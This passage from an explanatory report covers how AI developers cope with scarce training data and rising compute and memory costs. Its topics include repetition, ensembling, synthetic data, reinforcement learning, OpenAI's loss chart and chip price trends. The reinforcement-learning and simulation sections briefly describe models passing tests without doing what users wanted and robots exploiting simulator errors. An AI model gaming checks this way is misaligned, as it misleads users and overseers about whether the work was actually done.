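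Companies also have a commercial reason to refuse. If a manufacturer lets an AI developer train on its methods, the resulting model may help its competitors. Forethought notes that firms selling AI to businesses currently attract customers by promising never to train on their data. It expects this to change as AI becomes more valuable, because a developer could offer a company more for its data than the company expects to earn by keeping it secret. Alternatively, a private version of the model could learn from the company's data and work only for that company.

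Neither arrangement is certain to work. Managers may want to keep running their own business whatever the price, or hold out for more money. Employees may resist recording work that an AI would then take over. One reader claims in a comment on Depue's essay that many publishers who sold training rights in 2023 and 2024 now regret it because they value their data more highly. If that is typical, the most useful data will become more expensive as models improve.

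Private versions would make more data useful but would not add to a common supply of training data. A hospital's model might learn from its patients' records without giving the developer anything it could use to train the next general model. Forethought accepts that learning would be slower this way than if companies pooled their data.

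## What extra computation can do when the data are fixed

If chips become plentiful while usable text stays scarce, a developer will have more computing power than it needs to train on all its text once. The simplest way to use the surplus is to train on the same text again. Researchers call each complete pass through the text an epoch.

In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured how much this repetition is worth. For their models, up to four epochs were almost as good as the same amount of new text, and after that the gains shrank quickly, as Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, summarise the result. The 2023 formula converts repeated text into the amount of fresh text that would have helped as much:

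D_eff = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

Here U is the number of distinct tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and R* is a fitted constant of about 15.4. Because of the exponential, each pass adds a little less than the one before, so the total levels off at U(1 + R*), or about 16.4 times the number of distinct tokens.

| Passes over the text | Worth in fresh copies of the text | Worth of one more pass |
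|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 7.8 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 15.2 | 0.08 |
| Unlimited | 16.4 | 0 |

Under the re-estimated scaling law, four passes over Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would give a loss of about 1.945, compared with 1.944 for 5.6 trillion fresh tokens. Unlimited passes would lower the loss to 1.926, compared with 1.899 for unlimited fresh text. These figures combine constants from separate experiments, so they only illustrate the size of the effect.

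Repetition stops helping because a model can lower its training loss by memorising how a particular text continues instead of learning patterns that also occur in other texts. It has nothing to remember on the first pass, but by the tenth, memorising is often easier, and this doesn't help the model predict text it has never seen. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* proves a version of this for a simplified model, in which ordinary training can minimise the loss by relying almost entirely on details peculiar to each passage.

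The 2023 formula underestimates the loss after very long training, because under it another pass over the data never raises the loss. Kim and colleagues trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens and found that the loss on new text began to rise after enough passes. They note that Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same rise but left most of the affected runs out when fitting the formula.

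### Unlimited computing on 200 million tokens

Kim and colleagues' experiments, published in September 2025, are the most direct study of what a developer could do with fixed data and unlimited computation. They took 200 million tokens of web text and looked for the training method with the lowest loss on text they had set aside, however much computation it needed. They fitted a curve to each method's results and compared the levels at which the curves flattened out, because comparing methods at a single computing budget would not show which was best without a limit.

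The baseline was standard practice, with the number of passes and model size chosen as well as possible. It soon stopped improving. A tenfold larger model lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

The first remedy was stronger regularisation, which is any change to training that discourages memorising. The form used was weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. A parameter then stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up, so the model tends to keep patterns that many texts share and lose details found in only one. Developers usually set the decay to 0.1, but the best value for the two largest models was 3.2, about 30 times as high. With that value, at the largest model's learning rate, a parameter that no example supported would lose half its size in about 220 steps instead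 of about 6,900.

With the decay, the learning rate and the number of passes all tuned for each model size, larger models were consistently better. The loss followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions of parameters. Each doubling of the model roughly halves the part of the loss above 3.43. The formula gives 3.60 for 300 million parameters, 3.47 for 1.4 billion, and 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The largest model had seven parameters for every distinct token, 140 times the ratio that is best when computing is scarce.

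Kim and colleagues got below 3.43 by training several models and averaging their predictions, a technique called ensembling. The models were the same size and trained on the same text, but each started from different random numbers and was given the text in a different order. Three models of 300 million parameters beat the estimated limit for a single model of any size. By the 6ND rule, training the three took about 1.7 × 10^19 FLOP, about 30 percent more than training the single model with 1.4 billion parameters.

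One theory of why this works is that a passage often contains several clues to the next word, any of which is usually enough. A single model tends to rely on one of them, but models with different random starts rely on different ones, so their average uses them all. This theory fits the finding that large ensembles did better when each member trained for more passes over the data with less weight decay, which left each member somewhat overfitted by itself.

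| Method | What grows without limit | Estimated lowest loss |
|---|---|---|
| One model, strong weight decay | Size of the model | 3.43 |
| Ensemble of 300-million-parameter models, settings best for one model | Number of models | 3.34 |
| The same ensemble, settings best for the ensemble | Number of models | 3.27 |

Lowering the loss from 3.43 to 3.27 raises the geometric mean probability of the right token from about 3.2 to 3.8 percent. The best method let both the number of models and their size grow without limit. Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on larger datasets and estimated that, even with unlimited computing, the baseline would need 5.17 times as much data, or a little over a billion tokens, to reach the same loss.

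An ensemble takes a lot of computation to use, because every member has to process every question. Distillation avoids most of that computation by training one small model to imitate the ensemble's predictions. A distilled model with 300 million parameters kept 83 percent of the benefit of an ensemble of eight, and also beat the estimated limit for one ordinary model.

### How far the small experiments carry over

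Llama 3.1 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, 75,000 times as many as Kim and colleagues used in their main experiments. Their fitted curves predict that the fivefold saving will persist with more data, but nobody has tested this at anywhere near commercial scale.

One encouraging result comes from an experiment with more text, in which researchers continued training an existing model on mathematics. An ensemble trained repeatedly on 4 billion tokens beat the default method on the full collection of 73 billion, which the researchers describe as a 17.5-fold saving in data. The default run used the settings of the group that published the collection, so better tuning may account for some of the difference. The model had already learned from other text, so this result is weaker evidence about training from scratch.

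The computation required is easier to work out. Suppose a developer trained a model on Llama 3.1's text with the same settings as the largest single-model experiment, seven parameters per token and eight passes. The model would have 105 trillion parameters and need about 7.6 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 2,000 times the 6ND estimate for Llama 3.1 itself. This makes sense only if hardware is in surplus, as the abundance claim supposes.

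Even then, a method that makes the same text go five times as far would postpone a shortage by only a little under two years if the need for data keeps growing 2.4-fold a year. The baseline already repeated its data, so this delay would come on top of the gain from repetition.

Work in 2026 has confirmed the value of strong weight decay but added less to it. With 100 million distinct tokens and 257 million parameters, *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* reports a loss of 3.88 with ordinary decay and 3.42 with strong decay. The paper also helps settle a dispute about diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden words. Earlier studies had found that these models learned more from scarce text than ordinary models did. Here the diffusion model had a lower loss with ordinary decay, 3.60 against 3.88, but the two types were about equal with strong decay.

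Hiding some of the text still helps a little when it is added to an ordinary model's usual training. At each step the model predicts the next token twice, once from the intact text and once from a copy with some tokens hidden. With tokens hidden, it can't rely on recognising the exact passage. At 1.4 billion parameters, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. In models trained on 200 to 400 million distinct tokens, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much data.

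In the same experiments, extra text lowered the loss more for large models than for small ones, whereas the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues predicts the same reduction for both. A developer with a huge model and too little text is therefore worse off than that law predicts. A formula that links the terms for model size and amount of text was a better fit both for these results and for those of Kim and colleagues.

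Researchers can now compete on this problem in slowrun, a 2026 benchmark that fixes the training data at a sample of 100 million tokens of web text and leaves computing essentially unlimited. Stern and colleagues say this is comparable to the amount of language a person may learn from. They also say that heavy regularisation and ensembling keep helping in this setting well after ordinary training has begun to overfit.

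### Turning computation into new data

A developer can also use computation to produce examples that nobody recorded, for example by having a model write text. The simplest approach is to have the model paraphrase existing documents, but Qin and colleagues found that the benefit levels off. In *Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to get more from the existing documents. Ordinary training teaches a model how words follow one another within a document. Their method first trains a model on how documents relate to each other, then uses it to write a large new collection, and finally trains on the old and new text together.

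Training on text generated by a model can help because a model rarely learns everything its original training text could teach. But the generated text contains no information that was missing from the original. If no document describes how a certain factory handles a fault, a model trained on those documents can only guess. A model also repeats its own mistakes and seldom mentions facts that were rare in its training text, so if each generation of models trained only on the output of the last, rare facts would gradually disappear.

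Other synthetic data are unrelated to existing text. Stern and colleagues tested training a model on such data before it sees any natural language. One kind was strings of brackets in which every opening bracket is closed later, which gives the model practice in tracking connections between distant symbols. Another came from simulated grids of cells, where the model has to work out the rule by which each cell changes in response to its neighbours. A computer can generate unlimited amounts of both.

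With 100 million tokens of real text and a budget of 10^18 FLOP, neither worked as well as simply repeating the real text. Models trained with either one predicted real text worse, whether synthetic data took 1, 5 or 10 percent of the budget.

When the synthetic stage was added without reducing the amount of real text, it helped models trained on 50 or 100 million tokens, but the advantage was gone by a billion. Encouraging results from other small experiments on scarce data may also disappear at larger scales. An earlier claim of a benefit from the simulated grids also depended on the random starting values used in training. Stern and colleagues reproduced a 5.4 percent improvement, but better starting values helped the ordinary method more and closed the gap.

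The synthetic stage may fail because models forget what they learned in it. The skills from the brackets and grids faded once training switched to natural language. Mixing the two kinds of data throughout training preserved those skills but did not significantly improve text prediction. Stern and colleagues do not rule out synthetic data in general, and their results provide little evidence about text written by a capable model.

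### Learning from answers that a program can check

Reinforcement learning has done more than synthetic text to make models' abilities less dependent on recorded data. After pretraining, a developer gives the model problems whose answers a program can check, such as a sum with a known result or code that has to pass tests. The model makes many attempts, the program marks them, and training makes the steps in successful attempts more likely. The model can make thousands of different attempts at one problem, so computation supplies most of the training material.

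The clearest evidence comes from two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149. It attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, looked for the same effect in models anyone can download. Among models that reason step by step, those with equal pretraining loss improved over time at 52 percent of the pace of the best reasoning models (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). So about half of the progress did not depend on predicting text better. Some of that half comes from letting models think for longer before answering. Ivanov is unsure whether the result holds for the leading companies' private models.

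The method needs a checker, and a program can test whether code runs but not whether a legal strategy was wise or a novel is good. A checker can also reward the wrong thing, since code may pass every test without doing what the user wanted. Someone has to write the problems and the checkers, so the developer still needs recorded human work, though much less of it per hour of practice.

Learning from a model's own attempts also requires a model that sometimes succeeds. A thousand attempts at a problem will produce about one success to learn from if the model solves it once in a thousand tries, but almost certainly none if it solves it once in ten million. This is why pretraining still matters. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes pretraining as the stage that gives a model its knowledge and later training as what lets the model use it.

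It is unclear how widely the gains spread. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on several measures around the time developers began to use much more reinforcement learning. One index showed no acceleration, and its tasks allow a model only five attempts at working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. If that is right, the gains are largest on the kinds of task that developers chose to train models on.

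Simulation extends the same idea to tasks with many actions. The computer calculates the result of each action, so the model can practise for as long as chips are available. But outside games such as AlphaZero's chess and Go, simulators are imperfect. A simulated factory contains only what its makers knew to include, and a robot trained in it can learn to exploit errors in the simulation. More computation makes a simulation faster but not more accurate. Improving its accuracy requires measurements of real machines and materials, which somebody has to record.

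### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Outsiders had little evidence about whether the leading companies were running short of data until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most AI methods harness abilities that come from one source, a model trained to predict a very large dataset. He therefore proposes that companies track how well their models predict and use the results as a shared measure for safety rules.

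The accompanying chart shows the log-perplexity, or loss, of models going back to GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. It tested the models as they were after pretraining, so reinforcement learning does not affect the figures.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The geometric average of the probability a model gives to the right token rises by about 2 percent a year at the old rate and by about 17 percent a year at the new one.

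The ratio is less certain than the break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that other reasonable fits put the ratio anywhere from four to ten. A scaling law predicts the opposite, a gradual slowdown.

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. According to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), the company had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep part of the chart would be temporary, because it came from OpenAI fixing its pretraining, applying the research it had built up, and then using chips that had since become available.

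The flat part of the chart fits this well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 predicted text hardly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, and that steady improvement began with GPT-5.3. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own curve on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to METR's reading, which Techkoll reports, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear, partly because the loss had kept falling before then. The two companies used different test data, so only the shapes of the curves can be compared.

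Measurement problems could explain part of the break. The test sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the chart is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token can stay level while the model improves. That would make progress in the early years look slower than it was, but it would not produce the fall in 2026. Because the test consists of code, a company could also lower the loss by training on more code, which would improve the model less in other areas.

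Research may also have become faster. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase questions Ord's explanation and treats the chart as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of new training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI helping to discover them.

Two broad indexes of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no break in early 2026, which complicates all these accounts. Techkoll reports that three METR researchers offered a possible reason on 5 December. Models also differ in how well they use a long written chain of reasoning, and using it better can raise their scores while the loss stays the same. The researchers hypothesize that OpenAI's progress came mainly from reasoning until 2025 and more from prediction in 2026, so that the total rose steadily.

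### What the record means for a data wall

The loss in OpenAI's figures fell in 2026 after barely moving for almost three years, which shows that whatever had held the company back was not a permanent limit. Raschka draws the same conclusion. Many people had expected a "data wall", a point at which pretraining stops improving because developers have used up the good text, and someone who saw the figures at the end of 2025 could easily have concluded that OpenAI had hit it. Midway through those three years, Sutskever predicted the end of pretraining as people knew it.

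This makes it very hard to argue for a wall before late 2026, but it does not contradict the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, whose central date for using up public text is 2028. It also does not show that data are plentiful. OpenAI could have lowered its loss with larger models, better algorithms, licensed or synthetic text, or more passes over the text it already had. If it used mostly larger models and more passes, the gains should shrink as the loss approaches the lowest value that a fixed collection of text allows. If it used better algorithms, the same text may last considerably longer.

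OpenAI's chart cannot distinguish these cases because it plots the loss against dates. Raschka would like to see the loss plotted against training compute. The number of distinct tokens each model was trained on would be even more useful for judging whether there is a data wall.

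## How much computing a dollar buys

Developers replace recordings with computation when they repeat a text many times, train ensembles or have a model practise on problems that a program can check. How far they can take these methods depends on what computation costs. The usual measure is price-performance, the computing speed that one dollar of hardware buys after adjusting for inflation. Nvidia's H100 chip, which cost about $26,000 in 2025, can do up to 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or about 38 billion operations a second per dollar.

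Researchers get quite different estimates of how the amount of computing a dollar buys has changed over time, depending on the number format, price, inflation adjustment and weighting they choose.

### Choices behind the measurement

A chip can store a number in 64, 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter formats are less precise, but they take less memory and circuitry, so a chip can process more numbers at once. In Epoch AI's records of chip speeds, Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra of 2025 does about 8.6 times as many 32-bit operations per second as its P100 of 2016, which works out to a doubling every 3.0 years. At 16 bits, where the newer chip has special circuits for multiplying tables of numbers, it is about 130 times as fast, a doubling every 1.3 years. Nvidia's B200 of 2024 is slightly slower at 32 bits than the previous generation's H100 of 2022, but more than twice as fast at 16.

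Prices are hard to establish because large buyers negotiate them privately, and asking prices can be far above what people pay. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised rate was 29 percent higher at $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). This gap changes over time, so advertised rates can also misstate the trend in prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that providers leave their advertised rates alone for long periods and often adjust them only after contract prices have moved.

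Adjusting for inflation matters less, raising Epoch AI's latest growth rate from 45 percent a year to 49 percent. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* adjusts for inflation using American consumer prices, since no comprehensive price index exists for AI equipment. The result shows what a buyer gives up in other goods to get a given amount of computing.

Finally, a researcher can count every chip model once, count only the one on sale that offers the most computing per dollar, or weight each model by how much people spent on it. At the end of 2025 the average dollar bought about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second (a unit explained below), while a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e bought 3.6 × 10^12. Few buyers could get the TPU at that price, because Google made it mainly for its own use.

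### Why the older estimates differ

Epoch AI has measured price-performance several times:

| Study | Chips | What it counts | Doubling time (years) | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 470 graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed, each model once | 2.46 | 2.24–2.72 |
| 2022 | 26 of these that researchers used for machine learning | 32-bit speed, each model once | 2.07 | 1.54–3.13 |
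| 2022 | 57 of these that were the best value in some month | 32-bit speed, each model once | 2.95 | 2.54–3.52 |
| 2023 | 33 machine-learning chips | 32-bit speed, each model once | 2.1 | 1.6–2.9 |
| 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025 | Speed adjusted for number length, weighted by spending | 1.7 | 1.4–2.3 |

The intervals are at 95 percent confidence for 2022 and 90 percent for the later studies.

In the 2022 study, chips for machine learning seemed to improve faster than graphics processors in general. Epoch AI suspected that research labs had started buying better chips over the years, which would raise the average even if hardware progress hadn't sped up. The difference was also within the margin of error, so Epoch AI considered 2.5 years the more reliable figure. Its *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) repeated the measurement on a somewhat larger set of machine-learning chips and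 got 2.1 years, nearly the same as the 2022 result for such chips. Where a chip had no release price, the 2023 study estimated one from Google's cloud rental rates, assuming a 40 percent profit margin.

Other researchers had estimated doubling times ranging from 1.5 to 4.4 years. One 2019 estimate was 4.4 years for 32-bit arithmetic and 1.8 years for a fast kind of 16-bit arithmetic, but the 1.8-year figure was based on only nine data points. The 1.5-year estimate came from a dataset with errors that its makers later corrected. "Huang's law", named after Nvidia's chief executive, describes a faster rate of 25-fold in five years, or a doubling every 1.1 years. But it covers only speed, and faster chips have also become more expensive.

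### The 2026 measurement

Epoch AI's newest series combines estimates of how many of each chip the makers sold with estimates of what buyers paid. For each quarter, Epoch AI calculates

price-performance = Σ (TPPᵢ × unitsᵢ) / Σ (priceᵢ × unitsᵢ)

where i runs over the 24 chips. TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak number of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore has the same TPP. This makes chips with different formats comparable, but it leaves out part of what a developer gains by switching to shorter numbers.

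Between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, price-performance grew by about 49 percent a year, with a 90 percent interval from 36 to 66 percent. Most of the growth came late. The published figures for individual chips give these averages, where 1 is an H100 at its 2025 price:

| Quarter | Spending (billions of 2025 dollars) | Share spent on GB200 and GB300 | Price-performance |
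|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 3.8 | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q2 2024 | 26.9 | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 38.5 | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 42.9 | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 60.1 | 79% | 2.32 |

The GB200 and GB300 belong to Blackwell, the generation of Nvidia chips that followed the H100. Until mid-2024, most money went to the H100, and price-performance rose only 6 percent a year. It then roughly doubled each year while buyers moved to Blackwell. Once most of that move was complete, growth slowed again, and average price-performance rose only about 2.5 percent between the third and fourth quarters of 2025.

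The period therefore contains one large jump between generations, and the measured rate depends on where the series starts and stops. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 40 percent a year instead of 49. A longer comparison supports the higher figure. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at its launch in 2016 and has roughly 200 times the performance, so it provides about 37 times as much performance per dollar. That is close to 49 percent a year over nine years, though two chips from one company are a small sample.

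The series measures theoretical peak speed. In practice, training achieves between 20 and 70 percent of that peak, depending on the model and on how well engineers divide the work among chips. The series also counts chips when they are sold, which may be months before anyone switches them on.

Another limitation is that Epoch AI counts the chips Google and Amazon designed mainly for their own data centres at roughly what the companies pay their manufacturers, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. Google's TPU v6e and Amazon's Trainium2 therefore look cheaper than they would to an outside buyer. The effect on the average is small because buyers spent much more on Nvidia's chips. Without the TPU v6e and Trainium2, the average for the last quarter of 2025 would be about 2.18 instead of 2.32.

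### What 49 percent a year implies

At this rate, a dollar buys ten times as much computing after 5.8 years and a hundred times as much after 11.5. The confidence interval for a tenfold gain runs from 4.5 to 7.5 years. Almost no other product improves this fast, but training compute has been growing much faster, at fivefold a year.

Training Llama 3.1 took about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the 6ND rule. An H100 running at 40 percent of its peak would need about 26 million hours to do this, at a cost of about $60 million at the March 2026 rent of $2.35 an hour. If the rent doubled, most developers would reconsider the size of the model, so computing is not abundant in the practical sense that disk space for text is.

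The other, hypothetical run would apply Kim and colleagues' settings for scarce data to Llama 3.1's text. It would need about 7.6 × 10^28 FLOP, which would cost around $125 billion at the same rent. If the trend alone lowered that cost, it would take about 19 years to fall to what the Llama run costs now.

### Gains that can happen only once

Chips have improved partly because manufacturers fit more transistors on them. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, the number of transistors doubled every 2.9 years and 32-bit speed every 2.3 years. Over a decade, transistor counts grow 11-fold and speed 20-fold at those rates, so transistors account for most of the gain. Clock speed, the number of steps a chip takes per second, did not change significantly. The silicon dies could not grow much, because the largest had reached 858 square millimetres, the most a chip-printing machine can expose at once. Joining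 several dies in one package makes a faster product, but the buyer also pays for more silicon.

Combining shorter numbers with specialised circuits brought much larger gains. An ordinary processor fetches instructions and data for each small calculation. A tensor core, the circuit Nvidia added for machine learning, loads a block of numbers and does many multiplications and additions with one instruction, so less of the chip's area and energy goes on overhead. Compared with their speed at 32 bits, chips with these circuits were on average about 8 times as fast at 16 bits, 13 times as fast at 8 bits and 18 times as fast at 4 bits. Epoch AI equates gains of this kind with three to nine years of ordinary progress.

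Chip designers can't keep shortening numbers indefinitely. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and two more would leave a single bit. A 4-bit number can take only 16 different values. That is often enough for running a finished model, but training makes many tiny adjustments, and coarse rounding would erase most of them. Developers therefore usually train a model with longer numbers than they use to run it. Specialised circuits have a similar limit, since a designer can devote most of a chip to matrix multiplication only once.

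Progress has been much slower excluding the gains from tensor cores and shorter number formats. Epoch AI estimates that raw operations per second have then grown by around 20 percent a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes more than 12 years. This may be too pessimistic as a forecast, because designers neglected 32-bit arithmetic to make room for the shorter formats. Still, the slower growth suggests that the recent 49 percent will be hard to sustain through better transistors alone.

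Prices could also fall because sellers accept less profit. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e, valued near its production cost, provided about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs to other companies, which might force Nvidia to charge less. But once competition has removed the profit margin, prices can fall only as fast as production costs.

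### Why memory lags behind

A processor has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. Between 2012 and 2022, the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold, but the speed at which they could read memory rose only 17-fold (Ma and Patterson, 2026, *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*). Engineers call this growing gap the memory wall. Epoch AI's 2023 data show the same pattern, with memory capacity and speed both doubling about every four years.

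One cause is that arithmetic circuits can fill the whole area of a die, but the connections to memory sit along its edge, which grows more slowly than the area as dies get larger. AI chips partly get around this with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of several layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, placed right beside the processor. Taller stacks are harder to make. According to Ma and Patterson, the price of a gigabyte of HBM rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. The price of ordinary DRAM nearly halved in about the same period.

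DRAM is improving more slowly than it used to. Manufacturers once took three to six years to quadruple the memory on a die. The latest quadrupling, from the 8-gigabit dies of 2014, will have taken more than ten years.

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a review from August 2026, concludes that memory limits the speed of language models more than arithmetic does. It bases this largely on models that are answering users, and training is different. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, and the forward pass uses it for two operations per token, so the chip needs to process about 300 tokens each time it reads the parameters to stay busy. Training easily meets this condition because it processes thousands of tokens together. A model writing an answer produces one token at a time, so the arithmetic circuits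 are mostly idle unless the operator serves many users at once.

Reinforcement learning brings this problem into training, because the model has to generate thousands of attempts token by token. As developers shift computation to reinforcement learning, peak arithmetic speed becomes a worse measure of what they get for their money.

Memory capacity also matters. Training commonly requires 12 bytes per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 fills the memory of about 60 H100s before any text is loaded.

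### Memory prices in 2026

By the end of 2025, memory had become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52 to 63 percent of component costs in two years, while the dies that do the arithmetic stayed at 13 to 14 percent. Even if those dies were free, components would cost only about an eighth less. Better transistors still make each die faster, but they do little to lower the cost of the other components.

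Memory prices then rose sharply. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites figures from the research firm Counterpoint showing that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369 percent higher than a year earlier, while shipments were up only about 4 percent, so the average price must have risen about 4.5-fold. The rise has been slowing. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026) reports that contract prices rose about 80 percent in the second quarter and 40 percent in the third, with a 20 percent rise expected in the fourth. Yicai's *机构：北美CSP追加订单驱动，第三季度DRAM产业营收季增24.5%* (2026) reports a separate fourth-quarter forecast from the research firm TrendForce, of 10 to 15 percent for ordinary DRAM and 15 to 20 percent with HBM included, which implies that HBM prices are now rising faster than the rest.

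The slowdown is partly due to makers of consumer electronics struggling to absorb the higher costs, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), which also reports that long-term contracts cap the price of nearly half of all purchases. TrendForce expects smaller and smaller price increases in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026), but ordinary DRAM would still be 8 to 31 percent more expensive at the end of the year than at the start.

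TrendForce also expects HBM4, the newest generation, to cost between $3 and $5.50 per gigabit in 2027. Each chip in Rubin, the Nvidia generation after Blackwell, uses eight 36-gigabyte stacks of HBM4, which would cost between about $6,900 and $12,700 in total. By comparison, an entire H100 cost $26,000 in 2025.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that DRAM and flash together make up 47 percent of the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and will make up 68 percent in 2027. If total spending also rises by half in 2027, as TrendForce expects, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 percent. That fall is hard to reconcile with how quickly these companies plan to build, so the 68 percent estimate may be too high. But even the 2026 share means that much of the increase in AI spending is going to higher prices instead of more equipment.

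### Whether 2026 breaks the trend

Memory makes up a smaller share of a chip's price than of its production cost, because Nvidia charges several times what the components cost. Epoch AI estimates that component spending was $52 billion in 2025 and chip sales were about $196 billion, so HBM accounted for roughly a sixth of what buyers paid. If HBM became 4.5 times as expensive, as DRAM did on average, and chip makers passed on only the extra cost, chips would cost almost 60 percent more. That would cancel about 14 months of progress at 49 percent a year.

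The price rises announced so far are smaller. *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Nvidia's biggest customers have learned that servers with its AI chips will cost over 15 percent more from early 2027. Price-performance figures may also miss some of the adjustment. Nvidia reportedly plans to use memory stacks with eight layers instead of twelve in its Rubin Ultra chip, according to *Nvidia reportedly shifts Rubin Ultra toward 8-high HBM as memory costs rise* (Wang, 2026). If each layer holds the same amount, each stack will have a third less memory. The chip's peak speed could stay the same, in which case a measure based on peak speed would not show the loss.

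To stay on the trend, average price-performance would have to reach about 3.5 times the H100's 2025 level by the end of 2026. The GB300 offers only 2.33 times that level at its 2025 price, and about 2.0 times at a price 15 percent higher, so buyers would have to spend heavily on Rubin or on cheaper chips from other companies. *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, 2026) reports that Nvidia now ships more than 1,000 Rubin racks a month, or about 72,000 chips, the fastest start of any of its products. A new generation can improve price-performance even when it is expensive. A chip that was three times as fast as the GB300 and cost twice as much would raise price-performance by half.

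Flat price-performance in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that the trend has ended. Price-performance was also flat from early 2023 to mid-2024, then improved with Blackwell. It would be much stronger evidence if price-performance stayed flat after most buyers had moved to Rubin.

Rents are a more immediate measure, and they rose for most of the year. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that also helps developers find chips to rent, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Half the providers it asked had no H100s or H200s left, and some customers renewed old contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier. Most people in the market had expected rents to fall, because an old chip should lose value as better ones appear. If H100 rents had followed the 49 percent trend, the $1.70 contract would have cost about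 $1.14 a year later, but the index of completed rentals was $2.74 in October 2026. The two indexes use different methods, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

Renters of newer chips did not get much more computing per dollar. In mid-2026 an H100 rented for $2 to $3 an hour and a Blackwell B200 for $5.50 to $5.80, according to Digital Citizen. The B200 is about 2.2 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so renters paid about $2.50 to $2.60 for the equivalent of an hour on an H100. The companies that own the chips kept most of the gain in computing per dollar that Blackwell offers to buyers.

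The shortage may have begun to ease in the last weeks of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply that is testing the assumption that demand is insatiable. However, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that in the week to 28 November, the rent implied by market prices fell 5.7 percent for Nvidia's B300 but rose 4.7 percent for the B200. Rents for the H100 and H200 also rose.

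Sellers with unsold servers overestimated demand at current prices, and they can respond by charging less. Even if H100 rents fell by half from their October level, a training run the size of Llama 3.1's would cost about $35 million.

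## How fast training compute grows, and what could slow it

Meta published how many parameters Llama 3.1 has and how much text the company trained it on, so anyone can calculate its training compute with the 6ND rule. Most leading companies keep both numbers secret. Outsiders then have to start from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed of a chip × share of the peak achieved × length of the run

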